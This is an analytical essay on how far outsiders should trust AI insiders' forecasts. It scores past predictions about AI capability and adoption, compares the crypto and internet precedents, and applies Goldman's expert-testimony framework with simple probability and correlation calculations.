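LEAP participants also predicted when AI would match superforecasters' 2024 results on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill. The median prediction was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably already matched those results.

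All three groups predicted too late a date, but superforecasters came closest. They were the application experts on this question, because forecasting is their work. They expected a machine to be able to do their job sooner than the AI specialists did, although people sometimes suppose that application experts will deny that it could.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human scores date from 2024, and points out that professional forecasters had kept beating AI on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The first objection is fair, but the second is now much weaker. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best AI systems finished in a statistical tie on questions from May to August 2026.

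A group of 421 enthusiasts did better on short-range questions. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked them around the end of 2024 to make forecasts for 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores their answers. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. The group was very hopeful, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

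| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

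Their forecasts of test scores were good, and weren't consistently too high or too low. They badly underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. Part of the revenue error arose because the survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure. But Epoch AI estimates that even with the right figure, people who expected revenue to triple would have forecast only about $19 billion. The claim that insiders overestimate adoption is too simple, since even these enthusiasts didn't expect customers to spend so much so soon.

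Epoch AI also compared respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The first group predicted higher test scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

### Driverless cars and radiologists

The best-known failed predictions by AI insiders are about machines that replace people at work. In a 2015 talk, Chris Urmson, who then led Google's driverless car project, said his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son wouldn't need a licence when he became old enough to drive in four and a half years. In 2019 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said more than a million of its cars would be able to work as driverless taxis the following year. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car.

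By August 2025 Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, had about 2,000 driverless taxis in the United States, which has some 280 million registered vehicles. The forecasts were many years too early, but the technology has not failed. The taxis now carry passengers in several cities, and in California the number of trips grew eightfold in one year.

This was partly an error about capability. Driving is like the battery that needs five separate advances, because a car that can handle 99 situations out of 100 still needs a human for the last one, and roads have many rare situations. Waymo's cars stay within mapped areas and can get advice from remote staff. An engineer who watched a car drive itself well for an afternoon in 2015 had real evidence about ordinary driving, but not about the rare situations.

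Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, said at a 2016 event in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He then added that it might take ten.

Both dates have passed. The AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades famous predictions, counts the forecast as missed. Hospitals use AI to measure organs, flag urgent scans and sharpen images, but they still employ radiologists to read the results and take responsibility for them. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists than when Hinton made the forecast. Hinton told the paper that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

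Hinton's narrower claim may yet prove right, and on some tasks it already has. His advice to stop training radiologists was the larger mistake. A hospital that had followed it would now be short of staff, whatever the software could do. Before giving that advice, he needed to know how much of their day radiologists spend on images, who is liable for a missed tumour, and whether cheaper scans would lead doctors to order more of them. A radiologist or a hospital manager could have told him a good deal about each.

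### Company leaders' dated claims

Company leaders have fewer excuses than Hinton, because many of their forecasts concern their own products over a few months. In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Jessica Taylor, who posts on the forum LessWrong as jessicata, collects predictions like this and judges them each year. She called this one false "in the relevant sense", meaning that lines aren't a sensible measure of code. One commenter replied that Amodei might well have meant lines, and another linked to an assessment that the claim was untrue even at Anthropic.

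AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so Amodei's forecast was closer to the truth for companies like his own than for everyone else. In February 2026, Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, was writing about 4% of the changes recorded on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. The share of code that AI writes depends on how many programmers use it as well as on what it can do. Amodei could see how widely it was used at his own company, but that company was not typical.

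OpenAI judged for itself that it had met its target of an automated research intern by September 2026. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) later estimated that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, double the 23% they completed in March. They succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Whether these results meet the target depends largely on what one expects of an intern.

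Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that models would be able to work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. Today's models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so he was about right. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who invests in AI, said in 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians would probably emerge within a year. He was slightly early, but much closer than the researchers who had predicted 22 years.

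Other leaders' claims failed. In 2024 Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year, and jessicata judged this mostly false. AI Forecast Ledger counts as missed Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Only one of the five forecasts the ledger had settled by September 2026 came true, the one about the Olympiad gold medal.

We can't treat one in five as insiders' usual success rate, because the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are seldom cautious. Taylor gives a similar warning about her own list, on which most forecasts about 2025 were too optimistic. People who publicly predict what AI will do next year tend to expect impressive results.

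Some of the failed predictions were only about a year early. One person on Taylor's list gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. Another predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, by the end of that year. The best score then was 37.2%. Anthropic's new model scored 74.2% with the help of tools in November 2026, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

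The people who forecast a date that soon passed look worse than the LEAP panel, but they do better on the Brier score, where lower is better. The forecast of 60% for 2025 scores (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36, while the panel's 20% for 2030 scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. The questions aren't identical, but the 2025 forecast would have better prepared anyone planning for the effects of AI on mathematics.

### Programmers' misjudgments of their own speed

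People may also misjudge a technology they use every day. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes an experiment that METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks they needed to do on large software projects they already knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one.

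The programmers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Specialists in machine learning had predicted a 38% reduction and economists 39%, so knowledge of AI made no visible difference to the forecasts. The programmers, who knew the work best, came closest, but they also wrongly expected AI to save time.

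The programmers' error after the trial is more worrying than their error before it, because they were judging work they had just done rather than predicting an uncertain future. Perhaps watching AI type feels faster than typing. Many reports outsiders hear from AI companies rest on the same kind of impression, such as an engineer's claim that a new model has made her twice as productive.

METR began another study in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that the original group took 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took about 4% less time, and that range also included no change.

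These estimates are probably too low. Many programmers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most. METR thinks AI was speeding programmers up more by early 2026 but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

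This kind of selection effect would have made even an honest survey misleading, but in the opposite direction, because the most enthusiastic programmers would have gladly answered it. Their refusal to work without AI shows that they valued it, but the first trial had already shown that people could value AI and still work more slowly with it.

Although their calibration was poor, the programmers seem to have had some of what forecasters call resolution, in that they could tell roughly where AI would help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the second trial and estimated a saving of 6% over all tasks, but 12% on those where programmers had predicted a substantial saving before METR assigned the conditions. A manager could use their predictions to identify where AI would help while ignoring the size of their estimates.

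### Changes of forecast in late 2026

In November 2026, several prominent forecasters predicted that advanced AI would arrive sooner than they had expected. The AI Futures Project is a small research group known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reports that all its authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow it down. Previously, even the one expecting it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

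The year before, the group had moved its dates later. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, its rough median for an AI that could outdo the best programmers at an AI company was 2028. Later that year Eli Lifland, one of its authors, gave medians of May 2031 for an automated programmer and March 2032 for a superhuman AI researcher. The revisions in both directions suggest that the group responds to evidence, but also that it is risky to plan around any one of its dates.

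Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, changed his mind in the same week. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it advanced so quickly in mathematics.

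We don't yet know whether either revision made the forecasts more accurate. The new forecasts will have been better than the old ones if AI replaces the best researchers in 2027, and worse if it doesn't. The AI Futures Project's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. METR's first trial is a reason to be careful with that estimate, to the extent that it depends on how much faster the researchers feel they are working.

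Insiders' forecasts haven't all changed in the same way either. Ege Erdil has a direct commercial interest in automation as co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, yet he still expects a longer wait than Patel, a podcaster. In a debate that Patel published in late November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself beyond every human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

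### Errors by type of claim

Whether a forecast overestimates or underestimates progress depends more on the kind of claim than on who made it. Forecasts were mostly too low in areas such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can have a system practise millions of times. Most of the predictions that were too early depended on machines navigating streets or doing laundry, or on hospitals and employers reorganising. Revenue is an exception, because customers can pay for a tool long before they reorganise anything around it.

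| Type of claim | Who made it | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores and Olympiad mathematics, from 2022 | AI specialists and superforecasters | Both too low, superforecasters more so |
| Test scores for 2025 | Mostly junior people in AI | About right overall |
| Solving famous mathematical problems | AI researchers in 2023, LEAP experts in 2025 | Much too late |
| AI matching superforecasters | Superforecasters, experts and the public | All too late, superforecasters least |
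| Some video games and folding laundry | AI researchers in 2016 | Too early |
| Driverless cars | Urmson and Musk | Many years too early |
| AI replacing radiologists | Hinton | Too early |
| Share of code written by AI | Amodei | Too early |
| AI companies' revenue in 2025 | Mostly junior people in AI | Too low by almost half |
| Public concern about technology in 2025 | Mostly junior people in AI | Too high |
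| Time saved by AI in early 2025 | Programmers, AI specialists and economists | All too optimistic, programmers least |

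## Does the crypto precedent apply to AI?

Crypto's history makes an obvious argument against believing AI companies, since many crypto insiders were clever and committed and still expected far more than they got. Written out, the argument is:

1. Many crypto insiders were sincere and knew their technology well.
2. Their forecasts were wrong.
3. AI insiders resemble them.
4. So outsiders should discount AI insiders' forecasts.

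The resemblance between AI insiders and crypto insiders is a reason to doubt AI insiders' forecasts only if the two groups share whatever made the crypto forecasts wrong. Both groups are also good with computers, for example, which is no reason to doubt either.

### What crypto insiders got wrong

Nader Dabit, a software developer, is a good example of a sincere crypto insider. In a 2026 interview, The Blockchain Socialist's *Why he left crypto for AI w/ Nader Dabit*, he says he had spent almost four years at Amazon's cloud computing business, where the work had shrunk to small improvements. Crypto excited him because so little of it had been worked out, and around 2021 he decided to switch within a couple of days. He cared less about finance than about social networks that nobody could censor.

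People had also warned him that successful software is already hard to build, and that decentralisation adds constraints and makes it harder to attract ordinary users. He thought users would value its benefits enough to come anyway, but few did.

But Dabit also says that crypto has proved extremely good at trading and payments. Much of what its engineers promised eventually worked. Ethereum cut its energy use, though years late, and Maersk said the TradeLens shipping platform was viable. Most of the big failures were in adoption. Crypto's record therefore gives good reason to discount claims about adoption and some reason to be wary of engineers' dates, but little reason to doubt that engineers can build what they describe.

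### From crypto to AI

Dabit has since moved into AI. In 2023 he spent a weekend making an app on an AI model, and within a couple of days it had over 100,000 daily users, more than anything he had built in crypto. In December 2025 he became convinced by new models from Anthropic and OpenAI that AI could reliably do most coding work.

A sceptic could reply that the same enthusiasts follow whatever is new. Dabit partly agrees, describing himself as always excited by the cutting edge. If many people like him moved from crypto to AI, AI companies will have gained some of crypto's optimists through a selection effect. But Dabit had a better reason to join AI, because it already had users, whereas he joined crypto expecting them to come.

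His experience doesn't seem to have made him cautious about adoption. In the same interview he said that the job of a junior engineer who has just learned to code was "probably not gonna exist in six months", although he thought companies would still need senior people. He was predicting what employers would do, mostly from evidence about what the models could do. In a post from about September 2026, Narayanan wrote that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies and that they still need engineers, but he didn't say whether they still hire beginners.

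### Money, identity and slipping dates

Insiders in both fields have a financial reason to believe in their technology, but in AI the money depends less on belief alone. Dabit says that a crypto company with no revenue has to keep more people buying its token than selling it, so its staff spend their days talking up the future. AI companies need hopeful investors too. According to Capitalisn't's *What Everyone’s Getting Wrong About AI, with Arvind Narayanan*, AI-related industries received 71% of venture capital investment in 2025. But AI companies also sell a service, and customers who find it useless can stop paying, which gives the companies feedback that a rising token price doesn't. They still have a financial motive to exaggerate both capability and adoption, but paying customers make it harder to keep exaggerating what the current product can do.

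Shared identity looks much the same in AI as in crypto. Bethany McLean, a co-host of Capitalisn't, complained that many AI experts become advocates or even "AI prophets". Narayanan and Kapoor, who compare AI to electricity, wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in September 2025 that this view could count as sceptical only inside the Silicon Valley bubble. Such a bubble, like other sources of credulity, probably distorts claims about adoption most, because they take longest to test.

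Predicted dates have slipped in AI too, but some have also moved earlier. *AI in 2026*, by Sequoia Capital, an investor in the industry, says that "AGI in 2027" was common talk until mid-2025, when the consensus moved to the 2030s at the earliest. By November 2026, several forecasters had moved their dates earlier again. AI forecasters therefore seem more responsive to evidence than crypto's promoters, who mostly just postponed their dates.

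### Checking what AI can do

A mathematician who doubts an AI company's proof can often run it through a proof checker, a program that verifies every logical step. She still has to check that the formal statement means what the company says it does, but she doesn't have to trust the company's judgment. Outsiders can also run public tests on a released model. Where this kind of evidence exists, crypto's record is irrelevant, because we need precedents only for things we can't yet examine.

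Crypto went wrong even though outsiders could check its engineering. Most blockchain code is open for anyone to read, unlike the leading AI models, and much of the engineering held up. But outsiders couldn't verify in advance what people would do with the technology, and they can't do so for AI either.

Some capability claims also remain hard to check. In May 2026, Google said that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and several colleagues objected in *AI as Normal Technology* that the "single prompt" ran to thousands of lines, and that Google hadn't released the prompt, the code or the logs. Without these, outsiders couldn't tell how much the agents had copied from the simple operating systems that students often write as coursework and post online.

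Tests also measure some kinds of work better than others. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI is progressing rapidly on tasks whose results are easy to verify. But when they had AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. A company's claim that its AI has proved a theorem therefore warrants less skepticism than a claim that its AI is a good researcher.

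Experts in neighbouring fields have also judged AI more favourably than crypto. Over a thousand technologists signed the 2022 letter to Congress against crypto, whereas mathematicians outside the AI companies have confirmed many of the companies' results. Even Kapoor and colleagues, who have spent years criticising AI hype, now "expect AI capabilities to continue improving quickly". Agreement from known sceptics is better evidence than agreement from people who joined the field because they believed in it. Like the proofs and the tests, it is evidence of what AI can do, but it is little evidence of how fast a bank will change.

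### Warnings of harm

Some AI insiders warn that their technology could do great harm, which makes it less likely that they are simply trying to sell it. But a company that says its product could replace whole offices of workers is also advertising how powerful the product is, so such warnings don't prove that the insiders are disinterested.

A warning about a technology can also be a prediction about its adoption. Kapoor and Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, treats Dario Amodei's prediction of heavy white-collar job losses as one. Before AI can replace office workers on a large scale, someone has to turn the model into a product, employers have to reorganise, and regulators may have to agree. The crypto precedent applies to that forecast as much as it would to an optimistic one.

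Crypto's disappointing adoption is much less of a reason to discount insiders' warnings about hacking because, as the essay points out, an attacker doesn't have to wait for any organisation to adopt AI. If a model can break into a hospital's network, one person can use it to do that tonight.

### Wide use, few hours

More than a billion people use AI, the clearest difference between its adoption and crypto's. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* found in August 2026 that 60.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Among people with jobs, 40.5% used it for work. AI reached a similar level of workplace use in a third of the time personal computers took. With this much use, it is hard to argue that AI is a solution in search of a problem, as the 2022 letter described blockchains.

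But AI was in use for only 5.3% of all working hours, and it saved 2.1% of them. If AI users work about as many hours as everyone else, the average user spends five hours of a 40-hour week with it and saves two. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls adoption "widespread but shallow" because in most occupations fewer than half of workers use AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all, and that its effects on jobs and overall productivity had so far been small.

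The number of users shows that people want AI, a demand most of crypto lacked, but not that AI will transform their work when its makers predict.

### More code, few more releases

AI has spread furthest in software, so software offers an early test of how capability turns into results. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, combining public records with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. It compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

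The table shows the combined effects of autocomplete that suggests code as a programmer types, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved batch of changes, a pull request is a request for colleagues to review and accept changes, and a release is a packaged version of the software.

| Measure | Level after adopting AI tools (1 = before) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
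| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits therefore rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by bottlenecks. Each stage needs both the output of the stage before it and human effort, and more of one is a poor substitute for the other. With their estimates, the usual formula for such a stage is:

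1/Y³ = 0.75/X³ + 0.25/H³

X is the work arriving from the previous stage, H is human effort, and Y is what the stage produces. All three start at 1. Suppose AI supplies unlimited code while human effort stays the same. The term with X disappears, and Y can't rise above the cube root of 4, or about 1.59. Code goes through five such stages before release, so unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%.

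Demirer and colleagues say their model is highly simplified, but it shows how an engineer who correctly believes her tools write many times more code can still be wrong to expect many times more software. TradeLens ran into a similar bottleneck.

Use of new apps has grown even less than the number of releases. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of each month's new apps in their first three months didn't increase. The share of new iPhone apps that got fewer than ten ratings in that period rose from about 79% to 86%. Crypto also made it very cheap to launch tokens, and Dabit talks of perhaps millions of them, most of which nobody needed.

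The study probably misses some of the benefit because it leaves out software that companies write for their own use and measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. People may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, which would exaggerate the rise in coding. Demirer and colleagues tested for this with Docker, a popular programming tool without AI. Commits had a lasting rise of 23% after people adopted Docker, compared with 109% for agents that work alongside the programmer, so the increase in coding seems to be mostly real.

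### AI as a normal technology

The newsletter is named after *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products, and argue that each has its own speed limit. They expect the economic effects to take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor.

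Narayanan, who left crypto disillusioned, doesn't think AI will go the same way. The September 2025 guide in AI as Normal Technology says that AI won't become "a niche like crypto that most people can ignore". That view is compatible with very fast technical progress. The guide cites Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, who wrote predictions about 2026 five years in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate", but say that his predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo conceded. He is only one forecaster, and his critics judged his predictions, but his record is what we would expect if the crypto precedent applied only to adoption.

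A weakness of this view is that no laboratory result can count against it, as its authors acknowledge, because it expects slow effects even if capability advances quickly. Only figures on use and output can test it. The authors also have a stake in being right, with a book planned for 2027 and a new research organisation founded on the same outlook.

Not all insiders expect fast adoption, either. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) calls AI "still a rounding error in everyday life" and thinks the revolution could take a century. During a few weeks off work, he found it easy not to think about AI. An outsider who discounted every insider's adoption forecast by the same amount would expect even slower adoption than Lambert does.

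### Could adoption speed up?

The software study contains the best reason to think so. Autocomplete, which helped only with writing code, raised releases by 10%. Agents that work alongside the programmer, which also help with later stages, raised releases by a further 20%. Agents that work alone increased pull requests by more than they increased commits, because they can open the requests themselves. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the gap between code and finished software may narrow as AI takes over more stages. AI would then add to H as well as X in the formula, and the ceiling would rise.

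Use of AI at work is growing too. The Knight essay put AI's share of American working hours at between 0.5% and 3.5% in August 2024. Two years later the share was 5.3%, at least 50% higher. Crypto's believers also said adoption was about to take off, but they had no comparable figures from ordinary workplaces. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, accepts that organisations change slowly but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor use this to understate AI's impact.

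In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said his framework holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. Even that might not remove every bottleneck. A much better model could propose a new drug in an afternoon, but the clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and doctors found a faster way to run them.

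### What if the precedent is the internet?

On 27 February 1995 Newsweek published Clifford Stoll's article "The Internet? Bah!". Stoll was an astrophysicist who had been online for two decades and had caught a hacker or two (Poynter, 2015), so he was about as experienced as an internet user could be. He replied "Uh, sure" to a prediction by Nicholas Negroponte, then director of the MIT Media Lab, that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet (The Hustle, *Newsweek in 1995*).

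Negroponte was right, and an outsider who had discounted the enthusiasts would have been badly wrong. Stoll later wrote that few of his mistakes had "been as public as my 1995 howler", according to Houston Press. But he was right to complain that nobody was editing or checking what appeared online, which is still a problem. The enthusiasts he mocked had also expected networks to make government more democratic, and that forecast has proved much less accurate than the one about books.

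Stoll's experience may have been part of the trouble. WJC (2018), in *Re-reading Clifford Stoll’s 1995 Internet predictions*, notes that his book of that year had little to say about the World Wide Web, which was just becoming popular. He knew the older internet well and judged the new one by it. He also had a reason to be gloomy in public, since the book was called *Silicon Snake Oil*. (Narayanan and Kapoor called theirs *AI Snake Oil*, which is either a tribute or tempting fate.)

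Someone who starts from crypto will discount AI insiders heavily, and someone who starts from the internet will mostly believe them. Both can find many similarities to AI. To choose between the precedents, it helps to ask what each technology lacked. In early 1995, Stoll reasonably complained that there was no trustworthy way to send money over the internet, in a passage included in Elon University's database of predictions. But people wanted to shop online, and engineers soon built what they needed. Engineers built the technology for crypto too, but most people turned out not to want it.

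AI has the demand that most of crypto lacked. When the obstacle is technical, such as an agent that can't yet do open-ended research, the internet is the better precedent, and it would be rash to assume that the obstacle will last. TradeLens is the closer precedent when a hospital isn't willing to reorganise or several rivals aren't willing to share a system.

The internet is also a mixed precedent for investors. Narayanan told Capitalisn't that AI might repeat the dot-com bubble, in which share prices collapsed but many of the promised uses arrived over the following decades. People who expected great things of the internet in 1999 were right about the technology, but many of them lost a lot of money on internet shares.

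## How much weight should an outsider give to insider testimony?

A precedent such as crypto or the internet gives an outsider only a starting point. She still has to decide how far one engineer's forecast should move her from it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, deals with a general version of this problem. Alvin Goldman, a philosopher, imagines a novice who hears two experts contradict each other, can't judge the subject herself and has no time to learn it. He lists five kinds of evidence that could still give her a reason to trust one of them more:

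1. the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
2. how many other experts agree with each of them
3. what third parties think of their competence, including their credentials
4. their interests and biases
5. their track records

A novice can't check most of the claims in an expert's argument, but she can still watch how the debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, Goldman counts that as some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman is warier of quick, polished answers, since a witness can be coached to give them. Technology executives give many interviews, and their answers are usually quick and polished.

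Credentials are a form of agreement between experts, because examiners award degrees to people who have mastered what the examiners believe. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that someone understands how models learn, but examiners don't test candidates on how quickly banks replace their software.

Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of published studies of new cancer drugs as evidence of how interests can bias experts. It found that 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have paid for studies of their most promising drugs, which could explain part of the gap. Goldman worries more about a bias shared by a whole field, for instance when researchers who compete for funding habitually exaggerate their evidence to outsiders. A novice who asks a second researcher in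 such a field will hear the same exaggeration.

Alvin Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence an outsider has about which experts to trust. Few people can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice can therefore find out that an astronomer was right without learning any astronomy. Some good records are due to luck. If 1,000 people each make five yes-or-no predictions by tossing a coin, about 31 of them will get all five right. But many questions have far more than two possible answers, and a doctor who picks the right drug out of thousands probably didn't guess. A record also counts only for the kind of claim it covers. People in AI, for example, have erred in different directions about mathematics and driverless cars.

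Some philosophers doubt that any of this helps much. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) accepts that novices can't settle expert disputes, but argues for abandoning Goldman's problem. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues that experts are open to much the same biases as novices, and that their judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true. But an outsider usually only needs to know whether to raise or lower a probability, and by how much. These objections would be serious if she had to decide which expert was right, which is a harder task.

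### What one statement is worth

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that some AI milestone is near, and an insider then says it will come soon. How far she should move depends on how often insiders would say "soon" if the milestone were near, and how often they would say it if it weren't. Say the figures are 90% and 60%. Out of 1,000 milestones like this one, 200 would be near, and insiders would say "soon" about 180 of them. They would also say it about 480 of the other 800. So of the 660 milestones they called near, 180 really would be:

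(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%

The insider's statement raised her estimate by seven points. Now suppose the speaker is an expert in a neighbouring field who has no stake and would say "soon" 70% of the time if the milestone were near and 20% of the time if it weren't.

| Who speaks | Says "soon" if it is near | Says "soon" if it isn't | Outsider's estimate after "soon" | After "not soon" |
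|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| Neighbouring expert | 70% | 20% | 47% | 9% |

These inputs are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figures. The neighbouring expert misses more of the milestones that really are near, but her "soon" is much stronger evidence than the insider's because she seldom says it wrongly. The insider's "not soon" is slightly stronger evidence than hers because he rarely says it.

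The result depends heavily on the 60%. If insiders would say "soon" only 30% of the time when a milestone wasn't near, the same statement would raise the estimate to 43%. If they would say it 90% of the time whatever the truth, the estimate would stay at 20%. An outsider who hears that AI will change everything eventually is in roughly this position, since an insider could say so in any year. A precise, dated claim is stronger evidence partly because an honest insider sometimes couldn't make it. Narayanan and colleagues complain that insiders' predictions are "conveniently vague". By this reasoning, the vagueness makes the predictions nearly worthless as evidence, even if they are true.

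The outsider needs a record of how insiders' past claims of the same kind turned out, but she doesn't need to know why insiders say "soon" too often. Credulity, salesmanship and the tendency of believers to join the field would all raise the 60%, and the calculation would be the same whichever was responsible. She can also ask an insider about several milestones. If he expects one soon and another much later, she learns something about both, even if he is too hopeful in general.

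### Why a hundred insiders may count as five

Agreement among insiders does not always add evidence. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If the guru is right nine times out of ten, so is every follower, but a novice who has heard the guru learns nothing more from hearing that the followers agree.

Goldman shows that the problem extends well beyond blind followers. Suppose Ann says a milestone is near and Bob agrees. Bob's agreement adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree with Ann when she is right than when she is wrong. If he would agree with her 80% of the time in either case, his agreement adds nothing, even though he sometimes disagrees with her. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. An example is an employee who repeats the chief executive's forecast without examining it. But if a colleague studied the training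 results and would have objected had they been poor, her agreement can add evidence, even if she first heard the forecast from the same chief executive.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice with no evidence either way could assume that experts' opinions are independent. Goldman replied that people in the same field very often take their views from the same third person. Selection is a further problem, since the number of believers in a field depends partly on who applied to work in it.

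For numerical estimates, such as the number of years until a milestone, there is a standard way to allow for this. Let n be the number of people and r the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same mistake. If they are all equally reliable, the average of their estimates is as good as the average of this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

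The formula comes from the variance of an average, variance being the square of the standard deviation. If each person's error has variance s², the average of n correlated estimates has variance s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, while the average of m independent estimates has variance s²/m. Setting the two equal gives m. With r = 0.2, again an invented figure:

| Insiders | Equivalent number of independent people |
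|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 |

A hundred insiders count as about five independent judges, and adding more insiders could not raise the count above five. Ten people from different fields whose errors had a correlation of only 0.05 would count as about seven, more than any number of insiders.

If we apply this loosely to the earlier example, five independent insiders who all said "soon" would raise the outsider's estimate from 20% to about 65%, and a hundred would make her practically certain.

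The formula assumes that she doesn't know the direction of the shared error. If she knew that insiders' dates for some kind of invention were usually five years too early, she should add five years, and the hundred would then be more useful. The same discount applies to sceptics. Many of the researchers who doubted scaling in the AAAI survey had similar training and remembered the same disappointments, so their answers weren't several hundred independent opinions.

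### Does eminence help?

Perhaps an outsider should listen to the most respected person in the field rather than the crowd. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested this in six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. The 123 participants worked in fields such as medicine, animal health and ecology, and ranged from relative novices to people with decades of experience. After brief introductions, they privately rated themselves and one another from 0 to 10 on how well each would answer factual questions about the subject. Then they answered five to ten such questions, discussed the results and answered again.

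Participants agreed closely about who the best experts were. People's ratings of themselves correlated at 0.85 with their colleagues' ratings of them, and the correlation was high even in groups where most people had just met and had heard about a minute of each person's career history. The ratings also rose with years of experience.

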